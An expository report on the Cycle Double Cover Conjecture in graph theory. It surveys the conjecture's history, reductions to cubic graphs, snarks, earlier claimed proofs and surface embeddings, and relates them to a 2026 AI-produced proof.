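# Earlier approaches to the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture and their relation to the 2026 AI proof

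## The conjecture and where it came from

The Cycle Double Cover Conjecture comes from graph theory, the study of networks of points and connecting lines. It states that in any network where no single line is the only connection between two parts, there is a list of closed loops that together run along every line exactly twice. The conjecture first appeared in print in the 1970s, and for about half a century mathematicians proved it for one class of networks after another, but not for all networks. In July 2026 an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, proved it in full. The graph theorist Jim Geelen titled his notes on the argument *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (Geelen, 2026), though most writers still call it a conjecture.

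### Cycles and bridges

A graph consists of a finite set of vertices (points) and a set of edges (lines), each joining two vertices. Several edges may join the same two vertices; these are called parallel edges and count as different edges. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet it. A cycle is a connected subgraph in which every vertex has degree 2, or a closed loop that never visits a vertex twice. Two parallel edges form a cycle of length two, but going out and back along a single edge does not count as a cycle. Much of the difficulty of the conjecture comes from this exclusion.

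A cycle double cover of a graph is a list of cycles in which every edge occurs exactly twice. The list may repeat a cycle, and some graphs require this. For example, the only cover of a triangle lists that triangle twice. Carmesin's *The cycle double cover theorem* gives the example of the bowtie, two triangles that share a single vertex, whose only cover lists each triangle twice.

A bridge is an edge whose removal disconnects the part of the graph it lies in. If a cycle contains the edge between u and v, the rest of the cycle still connects u to v after that edge is deleted, so the edge is not a bridge. A bridge therefore lies in no cycle, and a graph with a bridge cannot have a cycle double cover. The conjecture says that bridges are the only obstacle, so every bridgeless graph has a cycle double cover. In *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"*, OpenAI set its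 model the problem for every finite bridgeless graph without loops (edges that start and end at the same vertex) and ruled out any proof that assumed the graph to be connected, planar or otherwise special. Excluding loops loses no generality, because each loop can be covered by listing it twice.

A good first example is K4, the complete graph on four vertices, in which an edge joins every pair. Draw a triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3, put vertex 4 in the middle, and run a spoke from 4 to each corner. Bonato and Nowakowski, in *Sketchy Tweets*, introduce the whole conjecture with a picture of K4. The drawing shows three small triangles around the centre and one large triangle around the outside. Each spoke borders two small triangles. Each outer edge borders one small triangle and also belongs to the large one. So the four triangles form a cover, and a table makes it easy to check, with a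 1 wherever a triangle contains an edge:

| Triangle | 12 | 13 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-2-4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1-3-4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2-3-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every column adds up to 2. Oum (2026) points out in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* that K4 has another cover, made up of the three cycles that pass through all four vertices: 1-2-3-4, 1-2-4-3 and 1-3-2-4. Each cycle misses one pair of edges that do not touch, and every edge is missing from exactly one cycle, so it lies in the other two.

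Every edge of a bridgeless graph lies in a cycle, so it is easy to find cycles that cover each edge at least once. Covering each edge exactly twice is harder, and one natural attempt at a proof fails because it can produce cycles that are not cycles in the original graph. The attempt replaces every edge with two parallel copies. Every vertex then has even degree, so the doubled graph splits into cycles that share no edge. But some of these cycles may consist of the two copies of a single edge, which in the original graph is only a walk along that edge and back. *The Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Greenhill, 2005) works through the mistake on a six-vertex graph, but it already occurs in K4. Removing the cycle 1-2-3-4 twice from the doubled K4 leaves two copies of the edge 13 and two copies of the edge 24, and each pair is a cycle of this kind. Removing the four triangles instead gives a valid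 double cover. The conjecture is that every bridgeless graph has a valid choice of cycles, which the doubling argument does not prove.

### Even subgraphs and addition modulo 2

Nearly all work on the problem looks for even subgraphs, which are more general than cycles. An even subgraph is a set of edges that meets every vertex an even number of times. Every cycle is an even subgraph. The bowtie, which consists of two triangles sharing a vertex, is also an even subgraph, but it is not a cycle because the shared vertex has degree 4.

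Every even subgraph splits into cycles that share no edges. Suppose we walk from any edge without using an edge twice. Because the degrees are even, the walk cannot get stuck at a vertex it has just reached for the first time, so it eventually returns to a vertex it has already visited. The stretch between the two visits is a cycle. Removing this cycle takes either zero or two edges from each vertex, so what is left is still even, and we can repeat the step until no edges remain.

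It is therefore enough to find a list of even subgraphs in which every edge occurs exactly twice, since each even subgraph can be split into cycles without changing the count for any edge. When the size of the list matters, mathematicians count the even subgraphs rather than the cycles. A k-CDC is a list of at most k even subgraphs in which every edge occurs exactly twice. For example, the three cycles of length four in K4 form a 3-CDC.

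Terminology varies between authors, which can make the literature confusing. In *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers*, Hušek and Šámal (2026) follow a common convention from matroid theory (an abstract theory of independence that applies to both graphs and vectors). They use "cycle" for an even subgraph and "circuit" for what this report calls a cycle. The choice between these two meanings of "cycle" doesn't affect whether a graph has a cover, but it does affect how many covers the graph has.

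Even subgraphs are convenient because we can add them. If we write each set of edges as a row of bits, as in the table above, we can add two rows column by column modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The sum is the symmetric difference of the two sets, which consists of the edges that lie in exactly one of them. For example, adding the rows for the triangles 1-2-3 and 1-2-4 cancels the shared edge 12 and leaves 13, 14, 23 and 24, which form the long cycle 1-3-2-4. The sum of two even subgraphs is even. If the first has a edges at some vertex, the second has b, and they share c of these, then the sum has a + b − 2c edges there, which is even when a and b are. The sum of two cycles may not be a cycle, since the two triangles of the bowtie add up to the whole bowtie. Even subgraphs therefore form a vector space over the two-element field, called the cycle space of the graph, which lets us apply linear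 algebra to the problem.

### Cubic graphs and snarks

A graph, such as K4, is cubic if every vertex meets exactly three edges. In a cubic graph, an even subgraph contains either zero or two of the edges at each vertex, so it is a collection of cycles that share no vertices and can be split into cycles in only one way.

A proper 3-edge-colouring of a cubic graph gives each edge one of three colours so that all three appear at every vertex. In K4, with vertices numbered 1 to 4, one such colouring makes edges 12 and 34 red, 13 and 24 blue, and 14 and 23 green. Each of the three 4-cycles then consists of all the edges of two colours. In any cubic graph with such a colouring, the edges of any two colours likewise form one or more disjoint cycles, and the cycles from all three pairs of colours together cover every edge exactly twice.

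That leaves the bridgeless cubic graphs with no proper 3-edge-colouring, which are called snarks. The definition usually includes further conditions to exclude trivial variations. *A survey of the cycle double cover conjecture* (Chan, 2009) also forbids loops and parallel edges, and requires that at least four edges be cut to separate the graph into two parts that each contain a cycle. The smallest snark is the Petersen graph, with ten vertices and fifteen edges, and for a long time nobody knew of any other. By Greenhill's account, the Croatian mathematician Blanuša found two with eighteen vertices in 1946, and Isaacs produced two infinite families in 1975. Martin Gardner suggested the name "snark", after the elusive creature in Lewis Carroll's poem.

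A snark can have a cycle double cover. The lecture notes *Cycle Double Covers* (2022), which follow Bondy and Murty's textbook on graph theory, describe one for the Petersen graph with three cycles of length 5, one of length 6 and one of length 9, which add up to 30, twice the number of edges. Snarks mattered because the easy construction from an edge colouring fails on them, and no other known construction worked on all of them.

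### Who asked first

The earliest printed version usually cited is in George Szekeres's 1973 paper, *Polyhedral decompositions of cubic graphs*. Szekeres called a list of cycles in a cubic graph a "polyhedral decomposition" if it contains every edge exactly twice. He was interested in the four colour conjecture, the then-unproved claim that four colours suffice for any map, and restated it in terms of such decompositions. He left it as an "open question" whether every bridgeless cubic graph has one. Zhang's 2012 monograph, *Circuit Double Cover of Graphs*, traces this question to page 374 of the paper. Paul Seymour independently stated the conjecture for all bridgeless graphs in "Sums of circuits" in 1979.

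Between the two, in 1978, Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh had asked whether every bridgeless graph has a list of cycles in which each edge occurs once or twice. This is equivalent to requiring that each edge occur exactly twice, though it looks weaker. When the cycles in such a list are added modulo 2, the edges that occur twice cancel, so the edges that occur once form an even subgraph. Including this subgraph in the list makes every edge occur exactly twice.

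Some mathematicians credited the conjecture to W. T. Tutte, one of the founders of modern graph theory. Herbert Fleischner, a graph theorist in Vienna, wrote to ask him about it, and Tutte replied on 22 July 1987. He too had failed to find an original reference. He thought the conjecture had been "well established in mathematical conversation long before anyone thought of publishing it". He did not remember mentioning it in his own work. The closest he had come was a paper from the late 1940s in which he showed that certain cubic graphs have covers.

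OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* names Tutte first among those who posed the problem and cites this letter. The letter doesn't seem to support that attribution, since Tutte described the conjecture as something people were already discussing and did not claim it as his own. François Jaeger, who surveyed the subject in 1985, wrote that "it seems difficult to attribute the paternity of this conjecture", and no evidence found since gives a reason to disagree with him.

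The letter also bears on the age of the problem. Reporters in July 2026 settled on fifty years, as in the headlines of Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. They were counting from print: 53 years from Szekeres, 47 from Seymour. Zhang (2026), in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, objected that the true figure is at least eighty, and published the full text of the letter in support. He had once put the age too low himself. Some time before 2010, in Fleischner's office, Fleischner asked him how long the conjecture had been open. Zhang guessed about thirty years, and Fleischner took the letter out of a folder and handed it to him. (Fleischner died in October 2025, nine months before the proof.)

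Zhang's figure of eighty years is partly an inference, because Tutte did not date the conversations he remembered. The firmest early evidence is Tutte's paper, which is dated 1948 in the letter and 1949 in Zhang's reference list, making it 77 or 78 years older than the proof. The figure of eighty assumes that people were already discussing the general question a few years before Tutte published special cases of it. That is quite plausible, but the paper cannot confirm it, because Tutte recalled that he did not state the conjecture there. When the proof appeared, the problem had been in print for 53 years and had probably been discussed for about eighty.

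On 10 July 2026, in a post that the technology site KOCPC reprinted, Ethan Knight of OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had produced a proof in just under an hour, with 64 subagents working in parallel. OpenAI released the proof and the prompt with the announcement. The argument takes about two pages. Carmesin confirms that it is correct. Several groups, including Carmesin and two colleagues, have since written it out in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The Decoder quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who called the proof elementary and thought that somebody could have discovered it in the 1980s. If he is right, most of the ingredients had been available for forty years. This raises the question of which earlier results the proof uses, which it doesn't need, and which unfinished lines of work it brings to an end.

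## Reduction to cubic graphs and the search for a smallest counterexample

For decades, work on the conjecture usually began by supposing it false. If some bridgeless graph has no cycle double cover, let G be one with the fewest edges. Every bridgeless graph with fewer edges then has a cover. Suppose some feature of G lets us shrink it to a smaller bridgeless graph and turn any cover of that graph into a cover of G. Then G has a cover, which is a contradiction, so G cannot have that feature. By 1979 this method had reduced the problem to cubic graphs, and the 2026 proof starts from that reduction. Mathematicians continued to exclude other features for more than forty years, but the proof does not rely on those later results.

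### Why cubic graphs are enough

Zhang credits the reduction to Seymour's 1979 paper, and Oum gives a short version. We can assume the graph G has no loops, because loops are trivial to cover, and that it is connected, because otherwise we could cover each component separately.

Suppose next that removing two edges e and f together disconnects G. We contract e, merging its two ends into a single vertex w. The contracted graph has no bridge, because any bridge in it would also be a bridge in G. It is also smaller than G, so it has a cover. The two sides now meet only at w and along f, so any cycle that crosses along f must return through w. We then pull w apart again and insert e into the two cycles in the cover that contain f. Every other cycle stays on one side and needs no change. (If e and f are parallel, contracting e turns f into a loop, and we replace the two copies of the loop with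 two copies of the cycle formed by e and f.) This gives a cover of G, a contradiction. So disconnecting G requires removing at least three edges, and in particular every vertex has degree at least 3.

The next step is to eliminate vertices of degree four or more by splitting, which replaces two edges vv₁ and vv₂ at a vertex v with a single new edge v₁v₂. Each split lowers the number of edges by one, but a careless choice of edges can create a bridge. If the two edges lead into a part of the graph that only one other edge, f, joins to the rest, then after the split f is that part's only connection and therefore a bridge.

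Fleischner's 1976 splitting lemma shows that a good choice exists. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be three edges at a vertex of degree at least four in a connected bridgeless graph, and suppose the graph stays connected when we remove all three. Then splitting off either e₁ and e₂ or e₂ and e₃ leaves the graph connected and bridgeless.

G always has three such edges. If removing v leaves G connected, we can take a spanning tree of the rest (a set of edges that connects all the vertices without forming a cycle) and add one edge to v. The resulting tree connects all of G and leaves at least three edges at v unused. If removing v disconnects G, each piece has at least three edges to v, because disconnecting G requires removing at least three edges. One edge from each piece to v is enough to keep G connected, which again leaves at least three edges at v unused.

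To turn a cover of the new graph into a cover of G, we replace the new edge with the path v₁–v–v₂ in each of the two cycles that use it. If one of these cycles already passed through v, it now visits v twice, and we split it there into two cycles. The result is a cover of G, which contradicts the choice of G as a counterexample. A smallest counterexample therefore has no vertex of degree four or more, and every vertex has degree exactly 3.

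The 2026 proof depends on this last step. At a vertex with three edges, the labels of a three-bit flow sum to zero, so any two determine the third, and the proof builds its label pairs from that relation. OpenAI's text takes the reduction to loopless cubic graphs as known and then applies the 8-flow theorem, which holds for every bridgeless graph. Oum uses the two-edge-cut step a second time because he proves the 8-flow theorem himself, and only for graphs that take at least three edges to disconnect. The proof treats every cubic graph the same way, whether or not it is a snark.

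### Small cuts and short cycles

Work before 2026 showed that a smallest counterexample must be cubic. It must also be a snark, because cubic graphs with a proper 3-edge-colouring have cycle double covers. Its cuts of three edges are restricted too.

Suppose three edges a, b and c separate G into two sides with at least two vertices each. Shrinking either side to a single vertex gives a bridgeless graph smaller than G, so both of the resulting graphs have covers. In each cover, every cycle through the shrunken vertex uses two of the three edges, and each edge is used twice, so one cycle passes through a and b, one through b and c, and one through a and c. We can therefore join the cycle through a and b in one cover to the cycle through a and b in the other, and do the same for the other two pairs. This gives a cover of G, so in a smallest counterexample the only three-edge cuts are the sets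 of three edges at a single vertex.

That excludes triangles, since three edges leave a triangle in a cubic graph. We can also see this directly by shrinking the triangle to a vertex, covering the smaller graph, and restoring the triangle. Each of the three cycles through the vertex takes the side of the triangle that joins its two corners, which covers every side once. Adding the triangle itself as a cycle covers every side a second time. A reducible configuration is a piece of a graph that we can replace with something smaller so that every cover of the smaller graph extends to a cover of the original.

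If the 4-cycle has corners A, B, C and D in order, deleting the opposite edges BC and DA leaves each corner with degree 2. Erasing the corners and merging the edges on either side replaces the path through A and B with a new edge p, and the path through C and D with a new edge q. The smaller graph has no bridge, because a bridge together with BC and DA would form a triple of edges whose removal disconnects G. The only such triples left are the edges at one vertex, and BC and DA share no vertex.

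Now take a cover of the smaller graph, number its even subgraphs, and label each edge with the numbers of the two that contain it. At a cubic vertex each number appears on zero or two of the edges, so the three labels must have the form 12, 13 and 23 for some three numbers. When we restore the 4-cycle, the outer edges at A and B keep the label of p, and those at C and D keep the label of q. Up to renumbering, p and q can share two numbers, one or none, and in each case the four sides can be filled in:

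| p | q | AB | BC | CD | DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 13 | 23 |
| 12 | 13 | 13 | 23 | 12 | 23 |
| 12 | 34 | 23 | 13 | 14 | 13 |

In the last row, for example, the edges at A have labels 12, 23 and 13, and those at D have 34, 14 and 13. In the first row, 3 is a new number that stands for the 4-cycle. Every cover of the smaller graph extends to a cover of the larger graph, so a smallest counterexample has no 4-cycle.

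Longer cycles have more outgoing edges and many more cases to check. Researchers usually measured progress by girth, the length of a graph's shortest cycle. Zhang (2012) gives the sequence of bounds in *Girth, embedding, small cover*, a chapter of his monograph. Luis Goddyn first showed that a smallest counterexample has girth at least 7. Sean McGuinness raised this to 8 and Goddyn to 9, with 10 announced; Chan credits Goddyn with 10. In 2000 Andreas Huck reached 12, using a computer to check the reducible configurations. Nobody improved on 12 before the 2026 proof.

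Connectivity was harder to deal with. Seymour asked for a proof that a smallest counterexample has no set of four edges separating one cycle from another, but nobody found one. *Cycle separating cuts in possible counterexamples to the cycle double cover* (Máčajová, Mazzuoccolo and Tabarelli, 2026), which appeared online in January 2026, was the last attempt before the AI proof. It labels edges with pairs of numbers, as in the table above. Cutting the four edges leaves two halves, each with four loose ends, and there are ten essentially different patterns of labels on those ends. Each half permits some set of these patterns. If both halves permit the same pattern, we can combine their labels into a cover, so in a counterexample the two sets share no pattern.

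There are more than 2¹⁹ possible pairs of sets. Máčajová and colleagues eliminated all but one, up to the order of the loose ends. They did this partly by swapping two numbers along a path through one half, which turns one permitted pattern into another, and partly by replacing a half with a smaller piece that has no cycles. They conjectured that neither half of the surviving pair exists. The 2026 theorem implies that the two halves can't both exist, since joining them would produce a bridgeless graph with no cover, but it doesn't immediately imply that neither exists.

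In hindsight, this paper is interesting for its labelling, which assigns a pair of numbers to every edge so that each number appears an even number of times at every vertex. The 2026 proof constructs exactly this kind of labelling, but for the whole graph at once, whereas the search for a smallest counterexample used the labels to repair one small piece at a time.

### Kochol's snarks

In 1980 François Jaeger and Ted Swart conjectured that no snark has girth above 6. If they had been right, Goddyn's first bound would have proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, because a smallest counterexample must be a snark of girth at least 7.

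In 1996 Martin Kochol constructed snarks of arbitrarily large girth in which at least five edges must be removed to separate one cycle from another. Because of these snarks, no finite list of reducible configurations can rule out every snark. Every configuration on such a list contains a cycle, so there is some length g such that each of them contains a cycle of length at most g. A snark of girth greater than g contains none of them. Raising the girth bound from 12 to 13, or to 1,000, would still have left infinitely many snarks. Nobody had an argument that worked for cycles of every length at once, which a proof along these lines would have needed.

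The bounds still had some uses. Zhang notes that a graph drawn on a surface of small genus (roughly, with few handles) has bounded girth, so Huck's theorem helped settle the conjecture for some families of such graphs.

### Sixty-four million snarks

The computer search listed every small snark instead of excluding features of large ones. *Generation and Properties of Snarks* (Brinkmann, Goedgebeur and colleagues, 2012) extended the published lists from 28 vertices to 36.

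At 28 vertices, only 0.00044% of cubic graphs with girth at least 5 are snarks, so generating every such graph and testing it wastes nearly all the effort. The new program builds each graph from one with two fewer vertices, by placing a new vertex on each of two edges and joining the new vertices. Suppose the smaller graph has a proper 3-edge-colouring in which the two chosen edges lie on the same cycle of two alternating colours. That cycle gains two vertices, so its length is still even and its edges can still alternate, and the new edge takes the third colour. The larger graph is then 3-edge-colourable and not a snark, so the program can skip building it. At 28 vertices, a single colouring rules out 85% of the possible pairs of edges on average, and two further colourings rule out about another 14%.

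The 36-vertex case took about 73 years of processor time on a parallel computer. Brinkmann and colleagues estimated that 38 vertices would take 1,100. They counted as snarks only graphs of girth at least 5 in which separating two cycles takes at least four edges:

| Vertices | Snarks | Of these, five or more edges needed to separate two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 6 | 1 |
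| 22 | 20 | 2 |
| 24 | 38 | 2 |
| 26 | 280 | 10 |
| 28 | 2,900 | 75 |
| 30 | 28,399 | 509 |
| 32 | 293,059 | 2,953 |
| 34 | 3,833,587 | 19,935 |
| 36 | 60,167,732 | 180,612 |

None of these 64 million graphs could have been a smallest counterexample, because their girth never exceeds 6 and even Goddyn's first bound excludes them. Huck's bound implies that a smallest counterexample has at least 126 vertices. In a cubic graph of girth at least 12, branching outwards for five steps from each end of an edge never reaches the same vertex twice, because that would close a cycle of length at most 11. Each end therefore accounts for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 vertices.

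The search was useful for testing stronger statements, to which the girth bound does not apply, mainly the strong cycle double cover conjecture. This says that every cycle of a bridgeless graph belongs to some cycle double cover. It is enough to check stable cycles, meaning cycles whose vertices do not all lie on some other cycle. At 36 vertices, 35,316 snarks have such a cycle. Brinkmann and colleagues found a cover for every stable cycle on their list, so the strong conjecture holds for all cubic graphs with up to 36 vertices. Together with an earlier theorem by their coauthors Hägglund and Markström, this implied that a bridgeless cubic graph of any size has a cycle double cover if one of its cycles misses at most ten vertices.

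They also looked for strong snarks, which remain uncolourable after we delete any one edge and merge the two edges at each resulting vertex of degree 2. Uldis Celmins had proved that a smallest counterexample must be a strong snark. There are none on fewer than 34 vertices, seven on 34, and 25 on 36.

Other tests of published conjectures showed that eight were false. One of these was that any set of disjoint cycles in a cubic graph belongs to some cover, provided that separating two cycles takes at least five edges and the graph is not the Petersen graph. This holds up to 32 vertices but fails for exactly twelve snarks with 34 vertices. Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that the smallest snarks had been misleading, which seems fair, since checking only up to 32 vertices would have given good evidence for a false conjecture.

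### Why a smaller cover may not extend

To see why ordinary induction doesn't work, suppose we delete an edge e from a cubic graph and erase its two ends, merging the two remaining edges at each end into one. Let f and g be the merged edges, and suppose the smaller graph is bridgeless and has a cycle double cover. We then want to put e back by joining a point on f to a point on g.

If some cycle of the cover contains both f and g, it is easy to extend the cover to e. The ends of e divide that cycle into two paths, and each path forms a new cycle together with e. Replacing the original cycle with these two covers e twice and doesn't change how often any other edge is covered.

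But the cover may have no such cycle. For example, cover the graph of the dodecahedron with its twelve pentagonal faces, and let f and g be opposite edges. Two faces contain f, two others contain g, and the first pair shares no vertex with the second. If we change only those four cycles, the new cycles can use only the edges of those four and e. Within that set e is a bridge, so no cycle can contain it. The larger graph does have a cover, but to find it we have to alter faces elsewhere or start from a different cover of the dodecahedron. The induction hypothesis guarantees that the smaller graph has a cover, but it doesn't let us choose which one.

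An obvious remedy is to prove a stronger statement, which gives a stronger inductive hypothesis, but one such strengthening is false. It fixes a set of disjoint cycles in advance and asks for a double cover that includes them, so the remaining cycles must use each edge of the fixed cycles once and every other edge twice. Archdeacon (1995), in *The Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, calls the failure of this strengthening a "stumbling block to inductive proofs" that people have met in many different contexts. The counterexample is the Petersen graph, drawn as two disjoint pentagons joined by five spokes, with the two pentagons as the fixed cycles.

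A short count shows why it fails. At each vertex, the remaining cycles must use the spoke twice and each of the two pentagon edges once, so one cycle uses the spoke and one pentagon edge, and another uses the spoke and the other pentagon edge. Every remaining cycle therefore alternates between spokes and pentagon edges. It must cross the spokes an even number of times to return to its start, so its length is a multiple of 4. The Petersen graph has no cycle of length 4, and with ten vertices it has none of length 12 or more, so every remaining cycle has length 8. But these cycles must use the ten pentagon edges once and the five spokes twice, so their lengths add up to 20, which is not a multiple of 8.

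So a strengthened induction hypothesis must be strong enough to control the restored edge and still hold for the Petersen graph. Several of the stronger conjectures were attempts to find such a hypothesis.

### Proofs claimed before 2026

At least one claimed proof met this obstacle. *A Constructive Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Souza, 2013), a preprint first posted in February 2012, set out to prove that any collection of cycles that share no edges extends to a cover. Souza's method deletes edges from the chosen cycles so that the graph stays bridgeless and a new collection of cycles replaces the old one. It repeats this until only separate cycles remain, then reverses the steps. Souza calculated that this would find a cover in time proportional to at most the fourth power of the number of edges.

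On 7 February 2012, Andrew King commented on Open Problem Garden's *Cycle double cover conjecture* that the Petersen graph seemed to be a counterexample to Theorem 2, Souza's main statement, and that Lemma 9 also had an unresolved problem. The first objection is certainly right. In the January 2013 version, Theorem 2 still covers every bridgeless graph and every such collection of cycles, and the two pentagons of the Petersen graph show that the theorem itself is false.

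Clarke's *Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (2014) tried a plain induction, adding edges one at a time and claiming that the cover could always be rearranged to include the new edge. Clarke posted the paper in January 2014 and withdrew it in March.

Three other claims are harder to judge:

- Radcliffe (2015), in *A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, reduced the problem to cubic graphs and studied certain cycles in the line graph, which has a vertex for every edge of the original graph and joins two of them when the edges meet. She claimed the strong conjecture for cubic graphs.
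- Tayebi and Alipour (2018), in *A Simple Proof for the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, claimed the strong conjecture for all bridgeless graphs. They gave each edge of each cycle a sign, treated the cycles as vectors, and looked at the smallest dimension these vectors can span, which falls by one when certain paths are deleted.
- Fischer (2023), in *The Cycle Double Cover Conjecture from the Perspective of Percolation Theory*, took the line graph of the line graph and translated walks in the original graph into sets of open and closed edges there.

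Nobody appears to have published a specific error in any of these three, and two of them claim more than the 2026 theorem states. Specialists nevertheless continued to treat the conjecture as open. In January 2026, Máčajová and colleagues were still narrowing down what a smallest counterexample could look like.

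## Covering by the faces of a surface

Another approach was to look for the cover in a drawing of the graph. The four triangles that cover K4 are the boundaries of the faces when we draw it in the plane, counting the outer region as a face. The same idea works for every bridgeless graph that is planar, meaning that we can draw it in the plane without crossings. For other graphs, mathematicians hoped to find a different surface on which the face boundaries would form a cover.

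### Planar graphs

A connected graph is 2-connected if it stays connected when we remove any one vertex. By a standard theorem, we can build any bridgeless 2-connected graph from a cycle by repeatedly adding a path between two different vertices of the part already built.

In a plane drawing of such a graph, the construction starts with a cycle that bounds the face on each side of it. Each new path runs through an existing face between two vertices on its boundary and cuts the face in two. Each half is bounded by the new path and one of the two arcs of the old boundary, so every face boundary is still a cycle. The edges of the new path lie on both halves, and each edge of the old boundary lies on one half in place of the old face. Every edge therefore lies on exactly two faces throughout, and the face boundaries of the finished drawing form a cycle double cover.

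This can fail if the graph is not 2-connected. When we draw the two triangles of the bowtie side by side, the boundary of the outer face runs around both triangles and passes through the shared vertex twice, so it is not a cycle. We can instead split the graph into blocks, the largest connected pieces that stay connected when any one vertex is removed. Two blocks share at most one vertex, and a cycle can't pass through that vertex twice, so every cycle stays within one block. Every block of a bridgeless graph is therefore also bridgeless. We can draw each block separately and combine the face boundaries from all the drawings. For the bowtie, this gives each triangle twice.

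### From a cover to a surface

Conversely, we can build a surface from a cover. As Carmesin explains, we take a disc for each cycle in the cover and glue its boundary to that cycle. Each edge lies in two cycles, so exactly two discs meet along it.

A closed surface is determined by its Euler characteristic (vertices minus edges plus faces) and whether it is orientable, meaning that "clockwise" can have a consistent meaning all over it. The four triangles of K4 give 4 − 6 + 4 = 2, the value for a sphere. The other cover of K4, by three cycles of length 4, gives 4 − 6 + 3 = 1, the value for the projective plane, which is the surface we get from a sphere by treating every pair of opposite points as a single point. If we do this to a dodecahedron drawn on a sphere, its 20 vertices, 30 edges and 12 pentagons become 10 vertices, 15 edges and 6 pentagons. The resulting graph is the Petersen graph,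 which has no 3-edge-colouring, but the six pentagons still cover each of its edges twice.

The discs fit together properly along the edges but may not at the vertices. Each time a cycle of the cover passes through a vertex v, we link the two edges it uses there. Each edge at v lies in two cycles and therefore has two links, so the links arrange the edges into one or more rings. Each link corresponds to a corner of a disc. If there is only one ring, the corners close up around v like slices of a pie, and the space near v looks like a piece of the plane. If there are several rings, the corners form several pies that touch only at their centres. Then v is a pinch point, and a surface with some points identified in this way is called a pseudosurface.

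The bowtie shows that pseudosurfaces are sometimes unavoidable. In its only cover, the two discs on each triangle form a sphere, and the two spheres touch at the shared vertex. Carmesin therefore states the 2026 theorem for pseudosurfaces: every bridgeless graph can be embedded in a pseudosurface (drawn on it without crossings) so that every face is a disc.

### The strong embedding conjecture

A strong embedding is a drawing of a graph on a surface, without crossings or pinch points, in which every face is a disc bounded by a cycle. The strong embedding conjecture is that every 2-connected graph has one on some surface. *Orientable embeddings and orientable cycle double covers of projective-planar graphs* (Ellingham and Zha, 2009) credits the conjecture to Gary Haggard, whose paper appeared in 1977. The graph has to be 2-connected because no cycle passes from one block to another, so the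 corners at a vertex where two blocks meet always form at least two rings.

The conjecture implies the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture. Given a bridgeless graph, we take a strong embedding of each block, and the face boundaries together form a cycle double cover, as in the planar case.

For cubic graphs the two conjectures are equivalent. mdevos (2007) gives a short argument on Open Problem Garden, which we can fill in using rings. Suppose a connected bridgeless cubic graph has a cover, and glue a disc to each cycle. Three edges meet at each vertex, and each has two links there. A ring needs at least two edges, because a cycle leaves a vertex by a different edge from the one it arrived on. Two rings would need at least four edges, so the three edges form a single ring. There are therefore no pinch points, and the discs are the faces of a strong embedding. The graph is also 2-connected, because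 if removing a vertex disconnected it, at least one of the pieces would have been joined to that vertex by a single edge, which would be a bridge.

This argument fails when four edges meet at a vertex. Suppose two vertices are joined by four parallel edges a, b, c and d. Using the cycles ab and cd twice each gives two spheres that touch at both vertices, even though the graph is 2-connected. Using the cycles ab, bc, cd and da once each gives a single sphere. A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture guarantees that some cover exists, but it might be one of the first kind.

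We also cannot obtain the general case from the reduction to cubic graphs. Suppose we split two edges e₁ and e₂ off a vertex of degree 4, cover the smaller graph, and then restore the vertex. Two cycles now pass through it along e₁ and e₂, and two along the other two edges. If these are four different cycles, the edges form two rings and the vertex is a pinch point. The cycles still form a double cover, but they are not the faces of a strong embedding.

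### Faces that run along an edge twice

A connected graph is easy to embed in a surface so that every face is a disc. We turn each vertex into a small disc and each edge into a band, attach the bands in any order, with or without a twist, and glue a new disc to each boundary curve of the result. Each band has two sides, so the faces together run along every edge exactly twice. But the same face may run along both sides of a band, in which case the edge is called singular.

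In a cubic graph, singular edges are the only obstacle to a strong embedding. A face that visited a vertex twice would use four edge-ends there, but the vertex has only three edges, so the face would use one of them twice. At a vertex of higher degree, a face can visit twice without repeating an edge. *Partial duality and closed 2-cell embeddings* (2015) shows that, in general, an embedding fails to be strong exactly when some face meets some vertex more than once.

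One hope was to avoid singular edges by using the simplest possible surface. The genus of a graph is the smallest number of handles an orientable surface needs for the graph to be drawn on it without crossings. In 1979 Seymour recorded what he called a "folklore conjecture, probably due to Tutte", that every bridgeless cubic graph has a strong embedding on a surface with the same genus as the graph. The conjecture is true for planar graphs but false on the torus, the surface with one handle, and counterexamples had begun to appear by the late 1970s.

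*Strong embeddings of minimum genus* (Mohar, 2009) constructs, for every n, a cubic graph with 18n − 6 vertices that fits on a torus but has no strong embedding on any orientable surface with fewer than n handles. A search for strong embeddings therefore can't be limited to surfaces with close to the fewest handles the graph needs. The construction starts with a planar graph in which many nested cycles separate a vertex x from a vertex y, and adds the edge xy. One handle is enough to carry the new edge over the nested cycles, but the two faces at the ends of the handle then merge into one that runs along both sides of xy, which a strong embedding doesn't allow. In a strong embedding, a face containing xy has to return from y to x by another route, which crosses every nested cycle. Mohar proved that this forces many of the original planar faces to stop being faces, and that the surface needs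 more handles as the number of nested cycles grows.

Another option is to start with any embedding and repair it. Ghanbari and Šámal (2025), in *Facial diagrams and cycle double cover*, studied the simplest repair for cubic graphs, which is to add or remove a twist in the band of one edge. The effect depends on how the faces use that edge:

| How the faces use the edge | Effect of twisting it |
|---|---|
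| Two different faces, once each | The faces merge, and every edge they shared becomes singular |
| One face, twice in the same direction | The face splits in two, and the edge is no longer singular |
| One face, twice in opposite directions | Part of the face reverses, and the edge stays singular |

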